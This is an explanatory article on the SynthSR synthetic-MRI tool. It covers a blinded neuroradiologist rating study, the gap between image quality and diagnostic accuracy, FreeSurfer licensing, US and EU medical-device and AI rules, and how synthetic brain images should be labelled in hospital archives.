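Here μ is the value from one scan and T is 1 divided by its variance, so certain values count more. The mask m is 1 where the scan covers the location and 0 where it does not, with a smooth transition between them. Suppose the axial scan gives a value of 0.8 with T = 4, and the sagittal scan gives 0.5 with T = 1. The combined value is

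(4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 0.62,

with the axial value counting four times as much as the sagittal one. Outside the axial scan's coverage, only the sagittal value counts, and the result is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The 1 in the denominator pulls weakly supported values towards zero, the network's default. A final part of the network turns the combined features into an image.

Seven board-certified neuroradiologists rated images from 44 people: 30 from a public Nigerian collection of healthy people and patients with dementia or Parkinson's disease, seven with a meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain), and seven healthy volunteers. For each person, the neuroradiologists saw the original scans beside two reconstructions in random order, one from MS-HVED and one from a more conventional network called SegResNet. Without knowing which was which, they scored both from 1 to 9 on several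 criteria and could not give the two the same score. The table shows the results for overall quality.

| Group | Average score, MS-HVED | Average score, SegResNet | MS-HVED preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nigerian cases | 5.3 | 3.6 | 187 of 210 ratings |
| 7 people with meningioma | 6.2 | 4.1 | 47 of 49 |
| 7 healthy volunteers | 6.9 | 6.2 | 34 of 49 |

The preference for MS-HVED is convincing, because all seven readers shared it in the Nigerian and meningioma groups and it persisted when the team withheld an axial or coronal scan from both networks. The reported p-values are probably too small, because the 210 Nigerian ratings were of images from only 30 people and the test treated them as independent. The Nigerian images' average rating of 5.3 is also close to the middle of the scale, so the readers found them better than SegResNet's but not especially good.

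When two readers scored the same image for overall quality, they differed by 1.9 points on average, more than the gap between the two networks in the Nigerian group. Readers agreed least on how visible the tumours were.

### Missed and invented findings

Muhammad's team did not ask the readers for a diagnosis, and the study gives no count of missed or invented findings. It does include examples of local errors that the readers noticed:

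- In a healthy volunteer, a fluid-filled space at the base of the brain was abnormally dark in both reconstructions.
- In one Nigerian case, SegResNet made part of the corpus callosum, the bridge between the two halves of the brain, too bright.
- In another, SegResNet blurred the border between the pituitary gland and the bone behind it.
- In a Nigerian case scanned at 0.3 tesla, both networks partly merged the left internal carotid artery with its surroundings, SegResNet more so.

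A bright patch in the corpus callosum could look like disease, and a blurred pituitary border could hide a small tumour. These examples show that such errors occur, but not how often. The readers could find them partly because they could also see the original scans. A doctor who saw only the reconstruction would have been less likely to notice them.

### Why good ratings do not show accurate diagnosis

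Quality ratings measure how an image looks, not whether doctors can reach the right diagnosis from it. In an extreme case, if SynthSR replaced every tumour with convincing healthy-looking tissue, its images could get the highest ratings for sharpness and freedom from artefacts, but readers would miss every tumour.

Less drastic errors have the same effect. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a small lesion, and a network makes all 100 scans cleaner but smooths away 8 of the lesions. Readers might prefer the enhanced images for most patients, even though they could find at most 12 of the 20 lesions in those images. Even asking readers to rate how visible a tumour is does not solve this problem if they already know from the original scan that it is there.

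A diagnostic study would have readers interpret the original scans and the enhanced images in separate sessions, far enough apart that they do not remember the cases. It would include healthy people as well as patients, and confirm each diagnosis through surgery, tissue samples or later follow-up. It would measure the share of patients correctly identified (sensitivity) and the share of healthy people correctly cleared (specificity). It would also need far more than seven tumours, because even if readers found all seven, the true miss rate could be as high as about 35%.

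Muhammad and colleagues do not claim to have shown diagnostic accuracy. They call for larger studies at several hospitals to test whether better-looking images lead to better diagnoses.

### What FreeSurfer's licence allows

SynthSR comes with FreeSurfer, which Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) distributes. MGH's *FreeSurfer Software License Agreement* (2011) states that the software is designed only for research and that neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor any other agency has reviewed or approved it. Users must acknowledge that "clinical applications are neither recommended nor advised".

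This wording discourages clinical use without forbidding it. An earlier licence was stricter and allowed FreeSurfer to be used only for "non-clinical, academic research purposes". A separate licence still covers three old viewing programs and requires FreeSurfer users to agree not to use them in evaluating or treating a patient.

The main licence also leaves the risk with the user. MGH provides the software "as is", has no obligation to maintain it, and requires users to protect MGH against legal claims arising from their use. The licence permits users to run the program, but whether they may use it as a medical device depends on national law.

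### US rules and a cleared product

In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. A 2016 law exempted some programs that support doctors' decisions, but not those that process or analyse medical images.

Most image-processing software reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The FDA has cleared programs that sharpen MRI scans or reduce their noise, and others that measure brain volume.

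NeuroQuant, a commercial program that labels brain structures and measures their volumes, first received clearance in 2006. Imaging Technology News' *Viz.ai, Cortechs.ai Collaborate to Treat Neurodegenerative Diseases* (2026) reports that its maker, Cortechs.ai, is adding the program to the platform of Viz.ai, whose software reaches nearly 2,000 US hospitals. The collaboration will focus first on multiple sclerosis.

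NeuroQuant's clearance does not cover SynthSR. If a hospital ran NeuroQuant on a synthetic T1 from SynthSR, the report would carry the name of a cleared product but depend on an image from an uncleared one. A doctor who read only the report might not realise this.

### EU rules for hospitals and for AI

Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the requirements for software also depend on its intended purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually has to be assessed by an independent certification body before it can be sold.

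Under Article 5(5), a hospital can instead make a device and use it on its own patients without that assessment. The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must run a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review its experience in clinical use. The hospital cannot transfer the device to another organisation.

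The hospital must also show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital wanting to use SynthSR could argue that commercial volume software needs a 3D scan, which some patients cannot tolerate. It would then have to show that its own procedure works for those patients. Downloading free software meets none of these conditions by itself, and the hospital would in effect take on many of a manufacturer's duties.

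The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment under the device rules. The original text applies the requirements to such devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital should check the amended law before relying on the 2024 timetable. The Act does not cover AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so it generally does not affect group studies with SynthSR.

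### What a free research tool lacks

A cleared device has a stated intended use, which covers what the product is for and usually which patients and scans it suits. Iglesias and colleagues instead describe SynthSR as accepting scans of any orientation, resolution and contrast. That flexibility is useful in research, but a doctor can't tell from the description when the measurements become unreliable.

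The manufacturer of a cleared device also has to control the device's versions and assess whether a change requires a new clearance. FreeSurfer's developers have no duty to test whether an update changes the volumes measured for a patient.

Incident reporting differs even more. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. SynthSR users report problems to a mailing list. When Tejendra Singh reported the white blocks in SynthSR's output, one person replied that it might be a graphics problem. This is normal support for free software, but nobody was required to investigate the cause or warn other users.

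A 510(k) clearance does not prove that a product is accurate on a given hospital's scans, because it rests on comparison with an earlier product and on test scans that may differ from the hospital's own. A hospital that had compared SynthSR with real 3D scans in 200 of its own patients could know more about SynthSR's errors on its scans than about those of a commercial product it had never tested.

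But a local test cannot replace the other safeguards, because it measures accuracy for only one version and one set of protocols and does not make anyone responsible when either changes. A hospital therefore needs local evidence even for a cleared product. For a free tool, it also needs a named person or department to control versions, investigate failures and stop its use if necessary.

### How to label a synthetic image

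Labelling matters most when an image leaves the research computer. The Hiroshima team converted SynthSR's output to DICOM, the standard file format of hospital archives, because the dementia scoring program VSRAD accepts no other format. A DICOM image can be stored in the hospital archive and listed alongside the patient's real scans.

Riedel and colleagues found no standard way to name such images and proposed one. The names of real scans start with "r" and those of synthetic ones with "s", followed by the details of the input in superscript. A synthetic T1 made from 4 mm coronal T2-weighted slices would be "sT1" with "4mmCorT2" as the superscript. This works well in a research paper because it shows how much detail the network had to estimate. But in a hospital archive, a single letter is easy to overlook and the superscript may be lost.

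A plain description would be safer, such as "SYNTHETIC T1 from 4 mm coronal T2, SynthSR 2.0, lesions may be missing, not for diagnosis". The DICOM file can also record that the image is derived rather than original. Because images are often copied or printed without this information, the warning should also appear on every slice. The hospital should add it only to the viewing copy, since text in the image could disrupt measurement software.

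The original scan should open beside the synthetic image at the same position in the brain, so a doctor can check any unusual feature and see what SynthSR may have removed. The original scan also shows which parts of the head the scanner covered. In Hiroshima, the 2D scans left out the top of the head, and SynthSR could not generate the missing part.

Volumes need the same label as images. A report that lists a hippocampal volume of 6.1 mL should state that the volume came from a synthetic T1, and name the original scan, the SynthSR version and the program that measured it. Otherwise, a doctor who finds the number a year later may compare it with a volume from a real 3D scan and mistake the difference between the methods for a change in the patient.
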